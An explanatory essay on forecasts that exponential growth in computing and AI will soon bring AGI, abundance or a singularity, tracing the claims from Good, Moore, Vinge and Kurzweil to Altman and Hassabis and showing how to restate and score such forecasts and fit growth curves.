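# Claims that exponential technology will soon transform the world: how they are made and how to assess them

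## What the claims say and where they come from

For about sixty years, some mathematicians, inventors and company founders have predicted that technology will soon transform human life. They base this on how fast some measure of technology is growing, usually computing power or, in recent years, the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some expect machines more intelligent than people, while others expect an end to material scarcity, much longer lives, or a merger of people with their machines.

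In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* puts this at roughly 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year, Hassabis had said that AGI would bring ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, or a century of change in a decade. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives both statements. The arithmetic is loose, because a century of change in a decade accounts for the tenfold speed but not the tenfold impact.

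AGI means an AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ, and Hassabis uses a demanding one that requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He proposes training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Abundance is the predicted state in which technology makes most goods and services so cheap that scarcity largely ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a version in which everyone has a life that today's billionaires would envy. Transcendence is the predicted escape from biological limits, through radical life extension, merger with machines or the copying of minds. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to combine their brain power with that of computers, and counts this merger as part of the "Singularity",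 the point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee.

### Exponential growth and two curves that resemble it

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage over equal periods of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is therefore constant. An economy that grows 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, while a quantity that grows 41 percent a year doubles in about two.

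| Number of doublings | Quantity multiplied by | Time needed if one doubling takes 2 years | Time needed if one doubling takes 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 32 | 10 years | 2 years 11 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | 5 years 10 months |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 years | 11 years 8 months |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 60 years | 17 years 6 months |

The number of transistors on a chip is usually said to double every two years. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a doubling time of seven months for the difficulty of the tasks that AI models can complete. Ten doublings multiply either quantity by about a thousand, which takes twenty years for transistors and less than six for task difficulty.

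Each doubling adds slightly more than all the earlier ones together, which is why exponential growth tends to go unnoticed for a long time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Halfway through the board the inventor has about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. The full board holds 18 million trillion. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings of computer performance since the Second World War, and so placed the world of 2001 at the middle of the board. He criticizes most forecasters for an "intuitive linear" view, in which the next decades bring as much change as the last ones did. O'Neill and colleagues make the same criticism, though they are far less cheerful about the outcome. The criticism is fair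 when forecasters accept that growth is exponential but still project it as linear, but it doesn't answer those who doubt that the exponential growth will continue.

An S-curve looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply rapidly until food and space run short. Hyperbolic growth eventually outpaces exponential growth because its percentage rate rises as the quantity rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the second five, and each later one half as long as the one before it, infinitely many doublings fit within twenty years, and the formula reaches infinity at the twenty-year mark. No physical quantity can become infinite, so growth must stop following the hyperbolic curve before then.

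### From Good to Kurzweil

The idea of runaway machine intelligence came before any growth curve for computers. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, finds an early version in Alan Turing, who thought in 1951 that once machines could think, they would soon surpass human abilities and should be expected to take control. In the same decade, the mathematician John von Neumann told his colleague Stanislaw Ulam that progress was so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes Ulam's recollection and remarks that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

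In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reproduces the central passage. Good also wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably consist of vast artificial neural circuitry, and that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones.

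In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a growth curve for computer chips. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number was about 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for the rate to change much for at least ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975 (ten doublings of 64 make 65,536). He had drawn the line through five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's article *1965*. He also foresaw home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communications equipment, but gave no dates. In the mid-1970s he put the doubling time at two years.

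Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, combined Good's idea of an intelligence explosion with the trend in computer hardware in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He wrote that people would have the technical means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In response to a critic's complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been making such promises for thirty years, Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it could also arise in ways other than AI, including computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

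Kurzweil generalized the curve into a law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of technology helps to build the next, so that progress is exponential and the exponent itself rises. From this law, the 2001 essay derives its best-known figure, that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Kurzweil has the rate of progress doubling every decade, and the figure appears to come from adding up the century's ten decades. If each decade counts at the rate it ends on, the total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 14,800. The choice between the two matters less than the unit, because progress can't be counted the way transistors can. Its rate has to be worked out from someone's list of the important changes of method and the gaps between them.

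The same essay predicts that $1,000 of computing will match one human brain around 2023 and all human brains together around 2049. People usually cite Kurzweil's later predictions of human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, which appear in both *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

Peter Diamandis, the founder of the X Prize competitions, and the journalist Steven Kotler applied the argument to material welfare in *Abundance* (2012). They claimed that within a generation technology could supply everyone with goods and services that only a wealthy few had been able to afford. Their case covers water, food, energy, health and education in turn, and superhuman intelligence is not central to it.

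### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Recent versions of the claim often place the start of the transformation in the present. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in a June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected AI systems that reach novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks perhaps in 2027. He also expected intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and wrote that with those two and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He described a singularity that arrives bit by bit along one smooth exponential curve, while people continue to enjoy ordinary things such as swimming in lakes. The blogger thezvi objected to this reassurance in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* because he thinks things go badly by default.

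Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, told the British prime minister in November 2023 that AI would bring a "universal high income" and that a time would come when nobody needed a job. By January 2026 he too was saying that the singularity had begun. prinz (2026) notes this in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, with some impatience at how many people had copied Altman's phrase. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the post-human Singularity has not arrived because human researchers still set the agenda, "yet the threshold has clearly been crossed". It cites results from ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for 167 years.

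Predicted dates for AGI have changed during 2026. Hassabis said in April that AGI was very likely within five years, in June that it was three to five years away, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻. The June estimate meant mid-2029 to mid-2031, and the October estimate meant late 2028 to late 2029. Kanchwala cautions that other outlets report different earlier figures. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has long put the chance of what he now calls "minimal AGI" by 2028 at about 50 percent. He means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. That is a lower bar than Einstein's, and this difference alone may explain why his date differs from Hassabis's.

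Others say that AGI already exists. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that it had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same of the company's model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. Within a two-month span, then, some well-informed people said AGI had arrived and others said it was two to three years away. Their statements alone don't show whether they disagree about what the machines can do or only about what "AGI" means.

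MacAskill and Moorhouse, philosophers who do not sell AI systems, expect that AI capable of doing research will compress a century of technological progress into a few years. Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic makes a similar claim in an essay, and the scenario *AI 2027* describes similarly rapid progress and gives dates for it.

### The argument in four steps

Different as they are, most of these claims fit one pattern:

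1. Some quantity has grown exponentially.
2. It will go on growing.
3. At a certain level it yields a certain capability.
4. That capability transforms society by a certain date.

Few authors defend all four steps. The table shows where each has put the work.

| Author | 1. Past growth | 2. Continued growth | 3. Capability | 4. Transformation and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good, 1965 | None given | None given | Argued: a machine that can design machines improves on itself | Asserted; machine probably before 2001 |
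| Moore, 1965 | Data | Argued, for ten years | Products named | None claimed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Cites the hardware trend | Mostly assumed | Argued, with doubts stated | Argued by analogy with the rise of humans; 2005 to 2030 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and later | Data on 49 machines | Argued at length | Argued from an estimate of the brain | Mostly asserted; 2045 |
| Diamandis and Kotler, 2012 | Examples | Largely taken from Kurzweil | Argued by sector | Argued by sector; within a generation |
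| Altman, 2025 | Asserted, no quantity named | Argued from feedback loops | Asserted | Asserted; the 2030s |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Implicit | Implicit | Asserted, with a date | Asserted; a century of change in ten years |

Moore's defence of the second step is the narrowest and the easiest to check. He calculated that existing methods could fit 250,000 components on a square inch, so 65,000 would need only about a quarter of a square inch. He also considered whether manufacturing yield or heat would stop the trend.

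Kurzweil has to argue that the trend will continue for much longer. He concedes that progress with any single method follows an S-curve, and he expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019. But he argues that a new method takes over each time, as transistors did from vacuum tubes and integrated circuits did from separate transistors. He supports this with a small mathematical model, in which *V* is computing power per dollar and *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, which means it grows exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself increases.

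The model produces exponential growth only because it assumes that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge. If computing power rose with the square root of knowledge, the same model would give a straight line, and if it rose with the square, hyperbolic growth. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because separate inventions multiply one another's effects. In his data, the doubling time falls from three years in the period before 1950 to one year around 2000, but a good fit to the past doesn't show whether the next method will arrive on time. Altman relies on similar feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research, revenue pays for more data centres, and robots eventually build robots. He gives no growth rate for any of these loops, so his account doesn't provide a curve to test.

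The third step is to translate a count of something into an ability. Kurzweil multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2 × 10^16 calculations per second for one brain. He says an error of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years, but the size of the shift depends on the doubling time. Vinge reports that at a 1992 workshop, one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's computing power, while another suspected a gap of up to a factor of ten billion. The first gap takes about 10 doublings to close and the second about 33. The two estimates are therefore 23 years apart if computing power doubles every year, and 46 if it doubles every two years. Vinge wrote that if the larger estimate was right, there might never be a Singularity, because hardware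 progress could level off first.

Both men also say that hardware is not enough. Vinge expected the software to be hard and to come after the hardware had surpassed the brain. Kurzweil calls computing capacity necessary but not sufficient, and hoped to get the rest by scanning brains in detail and copying their design. In newer versions of the claim, it is easier to mistake the measured quantity for a general ability, because it already sounds like one. O'Neill and colleagues project from their seven-month doubling time that AI systems will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. The doubling refers to the difficulty of certain test tasks, and a thousandfold rise on that scale has no obvious meaning for medicine or housing. They add that the trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

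Advocates offer the least argument for the last step, which the economist John Quiggin disputed in a 2005 review of Kurzweil that he reposted in November 2026. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) says he waited six weeks for his copy of the book to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for it to come by steamship. He argues that computing had advanced rapidly while transport had not improved, and that no product of recent biotechnology compared with penicillin. He says advocates usually reply that such limits will stop mattering once people can upload their minds or assemble goods from atoms. That reply answers a doubt about the fourth step by assuming a very strong form of the third. In his 2026 introduction, Quiggin considers it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as coding and mathematics and leave many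 others largely unchanged. The November proofs that impressed VentureBeat are as consistent with that outcome as with a singularity.

In 2001 Kurzweil applied his law to "all of technology". *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) restricts it to information technologies, whose products need hardly any material per unit, and explicitly excludes the rest. The law therefore doesn't cover food, houses and transport, which make up much of what abundance would have to include, unless they too become information technologies. Kurzweil believes medicine has already become one, because biologists can now read the genome and design treatments on computers, and his expectation that people will live much longer depends on counting medicine as one.

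## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

To check a forecast, a reader needs to know the quantity, the threshold it has to reach, the deadline, the probability the forecaster assigns, and the source that will settle the question. Moore's 1965 forecast of 65,000 components on a chip by 1975 includes the first three, but he gave no probability and named no source. Most claims about transformation include less, so the reader has to fill the gaps, preferably before looking at the evidence and in words the claimant might accept. If a gap can reasonably be filled in several ways, writing down two or three helps, because they often lead to different answers.

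### Altman's remark of December 2026

Altman said in a podcast released by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz on 6 December 2026 that the "SF crowd", meaning San Francisco's technologists, was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). The term "singularity" has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

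More specifically, Altman thinks the next generation of AI, given enough computing power, could come up with inventions beyond anyone's reach today. Stanciuc lists chips, nanobots and space elevators among Altman's examples. Altman also expects the common cold to disappear. He called the order of the inventions unpredictable and the trend certain, but gave no dates. In June 2025 he had written that humanity was already "past the event horizon". The two metaphors are compatible, since a traveller falling into a black hole crosses its event horizon before reaching the singularity. But they only put two events in order, and Altman hasn't said how anyone would observe either.

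In the same interview, Altman asked for common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, which he called a regretful conclusion for a natural-born "tech accelerationist". If the laboratories adopt such limits, the singularity might come later or not at all. Anyone restating the claim therefore has to specify whether it holds only if AI development continues unhindered, or regardless of what laboratories and governments do. The unconditional version is easier to score, because a conditional forecast cannot be scored if its condition is not met.

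Here are three unconditional restatements. Altman gave no probability, so all three leave it open.

| Version | Quantity | Threshold | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predictability | Forecasters' accuracy on 100 yes-or-no questions about the world three years ahead | No better than answering "50 percent" every time | Questions set in December 2026, scored in December 2029 | The organizer's published record |
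| Capability | Share of a standing expert panel who agree that AGI exists | More than half | End of 2030 | The panel's vote |
| Output | Annual growth of US real GDP | At least 10 percent | Some calendar year up to 2030 | US Bureau of Economic Analysis |

The predictability version is closest to what Altman described. According to a Chinese transcript of the interview on the portal ifeng, he said that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately and people in 2020 could still roughly predict 2025, but he now can't make a confident judgement about 2029. By his account, the foreseeable future has shrunk from twenty years to less than three. Probably no one in 2000 could predict 2020 that well, since a pandemic dominated the year. The main weakness of this version is that the result depends on who picks the questions, and a war could make the forecasts fail as badly as new technology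 could.

The capability version of the claim can use the definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments). It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in it. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, which rules out expensive demonstrations. This definition is far more precise than "AGI" usually is, but people would still have to vote on whether a system meets it. A "yes" would establish only the third step of the argument,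 the capability, and would not show that society had changed.

The output version tests the last step. GDP is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Nobody has to judge what counts as intelligence, and AI companies don't compile the figure. An economy growing at 10 percent a year doubles in a little over seven years, compared with about 28 years at 2.5 percent. The United States last grew by 10 percent or more in 1943, during the Second World War, so an ordinary boom is unlikely to satisfy the claim.

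Altman might well reject this version. He told his interviewers that AI is "massively deflationary" and that "GDP may go down" while the quality of life goes up a lot. Measuring output in real terms, which adjusts for price changes, meets part of this objection. Suppose a firm sells 100 hours of tutoring at $10 in one year and 300 hours at $2 in the next. Its contribution to GDP at current prices falls from $1,000 to $600, but its contribution to real GDP triples. If the tutoring becomes free, though, it largely drops out of GDP, however much the pupils gain. The output version could therefore miss an improvement in people's lives, and it would also miss a transformation that began in 2032. Someone who expects one of those outcomes can consistently give the output version a low probability.

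Even so, it is the easiest of the three to settle, and it concerns the predicted changes to the world. From here on, the test claim is that *US real GDP grows by at least 10 percent in some calendar year up to 2030*. Growth means the change in a full year's output from the previous year's, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's first full-year estimate. The claim specifies a calendar year because quarterly growth can be high even in a year when output falls. When the economy reopened in the third quarter of 2020, the bureau reported growth at an annual rate of more than 30 percent, although output for 2020 as a whole fell.

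### How wording moves the answers

Small differences in a question can shift the answers by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will overtake people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers that 2,778 of them gave in autumn 2023. One random subset estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls high-level machine intelligence. Another estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, which it calls full automation of labour. Both groups were asked to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

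An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. They were 69 years apart. The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), makes it possible to compare three rounds of the survey:

| Survey | Every task: 50 percent chance by | Every occupation: 50 percent chance by | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
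| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The 2016 survey already showed a gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and for full automation of labour. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on that survey, gives a 50 percent chance of full automation of labour within 122 years. In the 2023 survey, the dates for a 10 percent chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for high-level machine intelligence and 2037 for full automation of labour.

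Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem more remote. Respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read "occupations", or have answered about adoption despite the instructions. An advocate and a sceptic could each have quoted this survey accurately while giving forecasts 69 years apart.

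The forecasts also depended on the format of the answer. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought machines had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of being superior at every task. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The forecasts reached 50 percent at 17 years ahead for those who named years and 34 years ahead for those who gave probabilities. The headline date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, and nobody knows which format is more accurate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says the forecasts "should be treated as rough estimates".

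Forecasts can also use the same term for different things. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median date of 2030 for "human-level machine intelligence", but defines it as AI being better than people at every *cognitive* task. AI could meet that definition without being able to wire a house, but it couldn't meet AI Impacts' definition. The respondents were also different people answering later, so the 17 years between 2030 and 2047 don't measure a change of opinion. Other researchers repeated AI Impacts' survey in 2019 with altered definitions, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns that much of their data is not directly comparable for that reason.

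Even forecasting specialists can misstate a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute set up its expert panel because public debates about AI rarely end in "precise, falsifiable forecasts" (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The first version of the report, released in November 2025, stated that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario of AI progress. But the institute had asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030, so, as critics later pointed out, the panelists had not given that probability.

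The share of votes an expert predicts for an outcome can differ from the probability the expert gives it. Suppose an expert thinks that 80 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress was rapid, and that 20 percent would choose it if progress wasn't. If this expert gives rapid progress a 5 percent chance, the expected share is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20, which is 23 percent. An expert who trusts the panel to be unanimous and right would predict the same share if they gave rapid progress a 23 percent chance.

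The institute accepted the point and changed the text, which now says the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose "rapid". It sensibly asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas votes can be counted and the forecasts scored. But changing the text doesn't correct the answers already given. At least one participant admitted misreading the question, and nobody knows how many others answered with their own probability of rapid progress.

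Critics also objected to the choice of scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, AI could do about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loaded dishwashers in some homes. One of the report's authors, who was not speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" also covers slower futures, since anyone who expects less progress can still pick the nearest scenario. That is a fair defence of the question, but it means an answer of "slow" doesn't show how much progress the respondent expects.

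### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts, and even calibrated forecasts may not be useful. A weather forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be calibrated, but of little use to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

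The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. To compute it, write each probability as a number between 0 and 1, subtract it from the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), square the difference, and average the squares. Lower is better. Suppose two forecasters have each judged three events:

| Event | Outcome | Cautious forecaster | Squared error | Certain forecaster | Squared error |
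| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Happened | 90% | 0.01 | 100% | 0 |
| B | Did not happen | 70% | 0.49 | 100% | 1 |
| C | Did not happen | 20% | 0.04 | 0% | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.18 | | 0.33 |

Answering "50 percent" every time scores 0.25. The certain forecaster was right about two events out of three and still scored worse, because squaring makes confident mistakes count heavily. (Some versions of the score add the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.) The score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. Someone who believes an event has a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, 0.25 by saying 50 percent and 0.30 by saying 100 percent.

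Scores are comparable only when people have answered the same questions, since some questions are much harder than others. A sceptic of the test claim therefore has to give a probability, just as a believer does. Suppose the believer says 60 percent and the sceptic 2 percent. If no year up to 2030 reaches 10 percent growth, the believer scores 0.36 and the sceptic 0.0004. If one does, the believer scores 0.16 and the sceptic 0.96. A single result can't show which of them is the better forecaster, because even when a well-calibrated person gives events a 2 percent chance, about one in fifty of them will happen.

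### How claims avoid a test

Forecasters can avoid a score in several ways, often without meaning to:

- They give no date. Altman's prediction about the common cold can't fail, because the cure may always come next year.
- They move the date. "Within ten years", repeated every year, never falls due. Hassabis's estimate moved closer during 2026, which may be an honest response to new evidence, but the April, June and October versions each need a score of their own.
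- They redefine the term. An author who announces AGI under an easy definition can seem to have fulfilled a forecast made under a demanding one.
- They, or their admirers, count a miss as "essentially correct", a category Kurzweil used when he graded his own predictions.

Sceptics also make claims that cannot be checked when they predict that a bubble will burst "eventually", or insist that machines lack "real" intelligence and raise the standard each time a machine meets it.

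Some defenders of long-range visions object to scoring them, because a vision is meant to set a direction. People deciding what to build need a picture of what might be possible, and that picture can be useful even if every date in it is wrong. This is a good defence for someone who says that medicine should try to abolish ageing, because they have stated an aim without predicting anything and don't need to give a probability. It works less well for someone who asks investors or a government to act now because AGI will arrive by 2029, since the date is then part of the argument. A precise forecast can also guide people. Moore's forecast included a number and a year, and chip makers later used his doubling as a schedule.

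The defenders have a stronger case when they object to single deadlines. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* defines forecast quality as a combination of accuracy and timing, and someone who foresaw a transformation decades ahead but placed it two years too early has done better than someone who did not foresee it at all. A yes-or-no question about 2030 treats the two alike. Asking for probabilities at several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2060, would let forecasters who expect the change but are unsure when it will come say so and still receive a score.

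## Fitting a growth curve and extending it

Past data can show whether a quantity has grown exponentially, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it will continue to. Most disputes about exponential technology concern this second step of the argument.

### Reading the shape

A logarithmic plot makes the shape of growth easier to see. Each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

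| Shape | Formula | Growth rate at any moment | On a logarithmic plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | x = x₀ e^(rt) | r | Straight line |
| Logistic (S-curve) | x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − h))) | r(1 − x/K) | Straight at first, then flattening towards K |
| Hyperbolic | x = C / (T − t) | x/C | Bends upward, vertical at date T |

Here *x* is the quantity, *t* is the time in years, *x₀* is the starting value and *r* is the initial growth rate. *K* is the ceiling, *h* is the date when the quantity reaches half the ceiling, *T* is the date when the hyperbolic formula reaches infinity, and *C* is a constant. An exponential doubles every 0.693/*r* years, so a quantity that doubles every two years has an *r* of 0.347.

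In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss the possibility of hyperbolic growth if AI speeds up AI research. They add that in finite natural systems, friction usually bends such a curve into an S long before the date when it would reach infinity, and that nobody knows where this would happen for AI.

The logistic formula explains why early data cannot reveal a ceiling. With an initial doubling time of two years, the curve behaves like this:

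| Share of the ceiling | Growth rate compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate | Years before or after the halfway point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 2.0 years | 13.3 before |
| 10% | 90% | 2.2 years | 6.3 before |
| 50% | 50% | 4 years | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 20 years | 6.3 after |

A logistic curve that starts out doubling every two years has a growth rate only 10 percent below its starting rate when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. A little over six years later, the growth rate is half the starting rate. A forecaster who extends the two-year doubling from a tenth of the ceiling expects a 32-fold rise over the next ten years, but the logistic curve rises 7.8-fold.

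Real data also fluctuate, which hides the bend for longer. Suppose yearly growth, measured in natural logarithms, typically strays from its average by 0.2 (very roughly, 20 percent up or down). At a tenth of the ceiling, the yearly growth rate has fallen by only 0.035. Even someone who knew the original rate exactly would need about 130 years of data at the slower rate to distinguish the slowdown from the fluctuations with 95 percent confidence. At half the ceiling, where the rate has fallen by 0.17, five or six years would be enough.

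The same problem affects sceptics who fit an S-curve to early data and predict where it will level off. When a quantity is at 1 percent of one possible ceiling, a ceiling ten times higher would change its current growth rate by less than 1 percent. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* notes that S-curve models are compatible with the history of transistors, and one analysis has fitted an S-curve to the research organization METR's data on the length of tasks that AI can complete. But a good fit doesn't locate the ceiling, so evidence about ceilings has to come from outside the curve, for example from physics, budgets or the number of possible customers.

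### When one technology takes over from another

If Kurzweil is right that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off, a chain of S-curves can add up to an exponential. He counts five such technologies in computing: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

The chain stays exponential only if each new technology takes over on schedule. If each technology's ceiling is 32 times the previous one's, and a successor takes over every ten years, the chain doubles every two years. If successors take fifteen years instead, the doubling time lengthens to three years. If a successor never arrives, growth levels off and the whole chain forms an S-curve.

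Five successive technologies give four successful handovers. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate chances from a short record, puts the chance of another success after *n* successes in *n* attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which here is five in six. That is probably too high, since computing became the favourite example because its handovers succeeded. Passenger aircraft, by contrast, went from propellers to jets, but no faster successor has replaced the jet.

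Kurzweil claims more than steady exponential growth. His curves bend upward even on a logarithmic plot, and he fits them with a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. His doubling time fell from three years to one in about fifty years, so the growth rate tripled. If the rate had kept tripling every fifty years, computing power per dollar would have doubled about 33 times between 2000 and 2025, a ten-billion-fold rise. If the doubling time had stayed at one year, the rise would have been 34-million-fold.

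Genewein and colleagues estimate that the actual improvement was a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades. At that rate, 25 years bring a 25,000-fold rise. The measures differ somewhat, and a sixty-year average can include faster and slower periods, but recent chips have improved at almost the same pace. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. The exponential trend has therefore continued since 2001, but without the acceleration Kurzweil predicted.

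The upward bend depends heavily on which machines go on the chart. Mechanical calculators improved slowly and silicon chips improved fast, so any smooth curve fitted to both has to bend upward, and extending the curve continues the bend into the future. Two straight lines with a break between them could describe much the same history, but they would predict no further acceleration. The oldest machines therefore strongly influence the forecast, although they have the least to do with modern chips. There is also evidence for the bend beyond Kurzweil's chart. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) cites separate research that found faster-than-exponential improvement in information technologies over long periods.

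The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis accuses Kurzweil of mistaking the early part of a logistic curve for an exponential. He also objects to the idea of a "knee" where the curve turns steep. An exponential has no knee, since the point where it seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil's other charts plot milestones in history against the gaps between them. The choice of points matters even more there, because people remember recent events in finer detail and so list more of them. In 2021 Modis looked for milestones from the previous twenty years that ranked with the internet, the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure. He found none, while the exponential trend implied five. His count involves as much judgement as the charts he criticizes, and someone repeating it after the AI results of 2026 might well add one or two.

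### Progress with time or progress with production

Researchers can measure the error in extending a curve by testing the method on technologies whose later history is known. They have mostly done this with costs, because dollars per unit let them compare a transistor with a tonne of plastic.

Moore's law, in the general form that these researchers use, holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles. The usual explanation is that makers learn by making. In symbols:

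- Moore: cost = A e^(−at), where *t* is time
- Wright: cost = B y^(−w), where *y* is cumulative production

The two laws coincide when cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate *g*, then *w* = *a*/*g*. The cost of solar panels, for example, has fallen by about 10 percent a year since 1980, and Nagy and colleagues estimate that production doubled roughly every three years. Cost therefore fell by about 26 percent with each doubling of production, but the data alone aren't enough to tell whether time or production was responsible.

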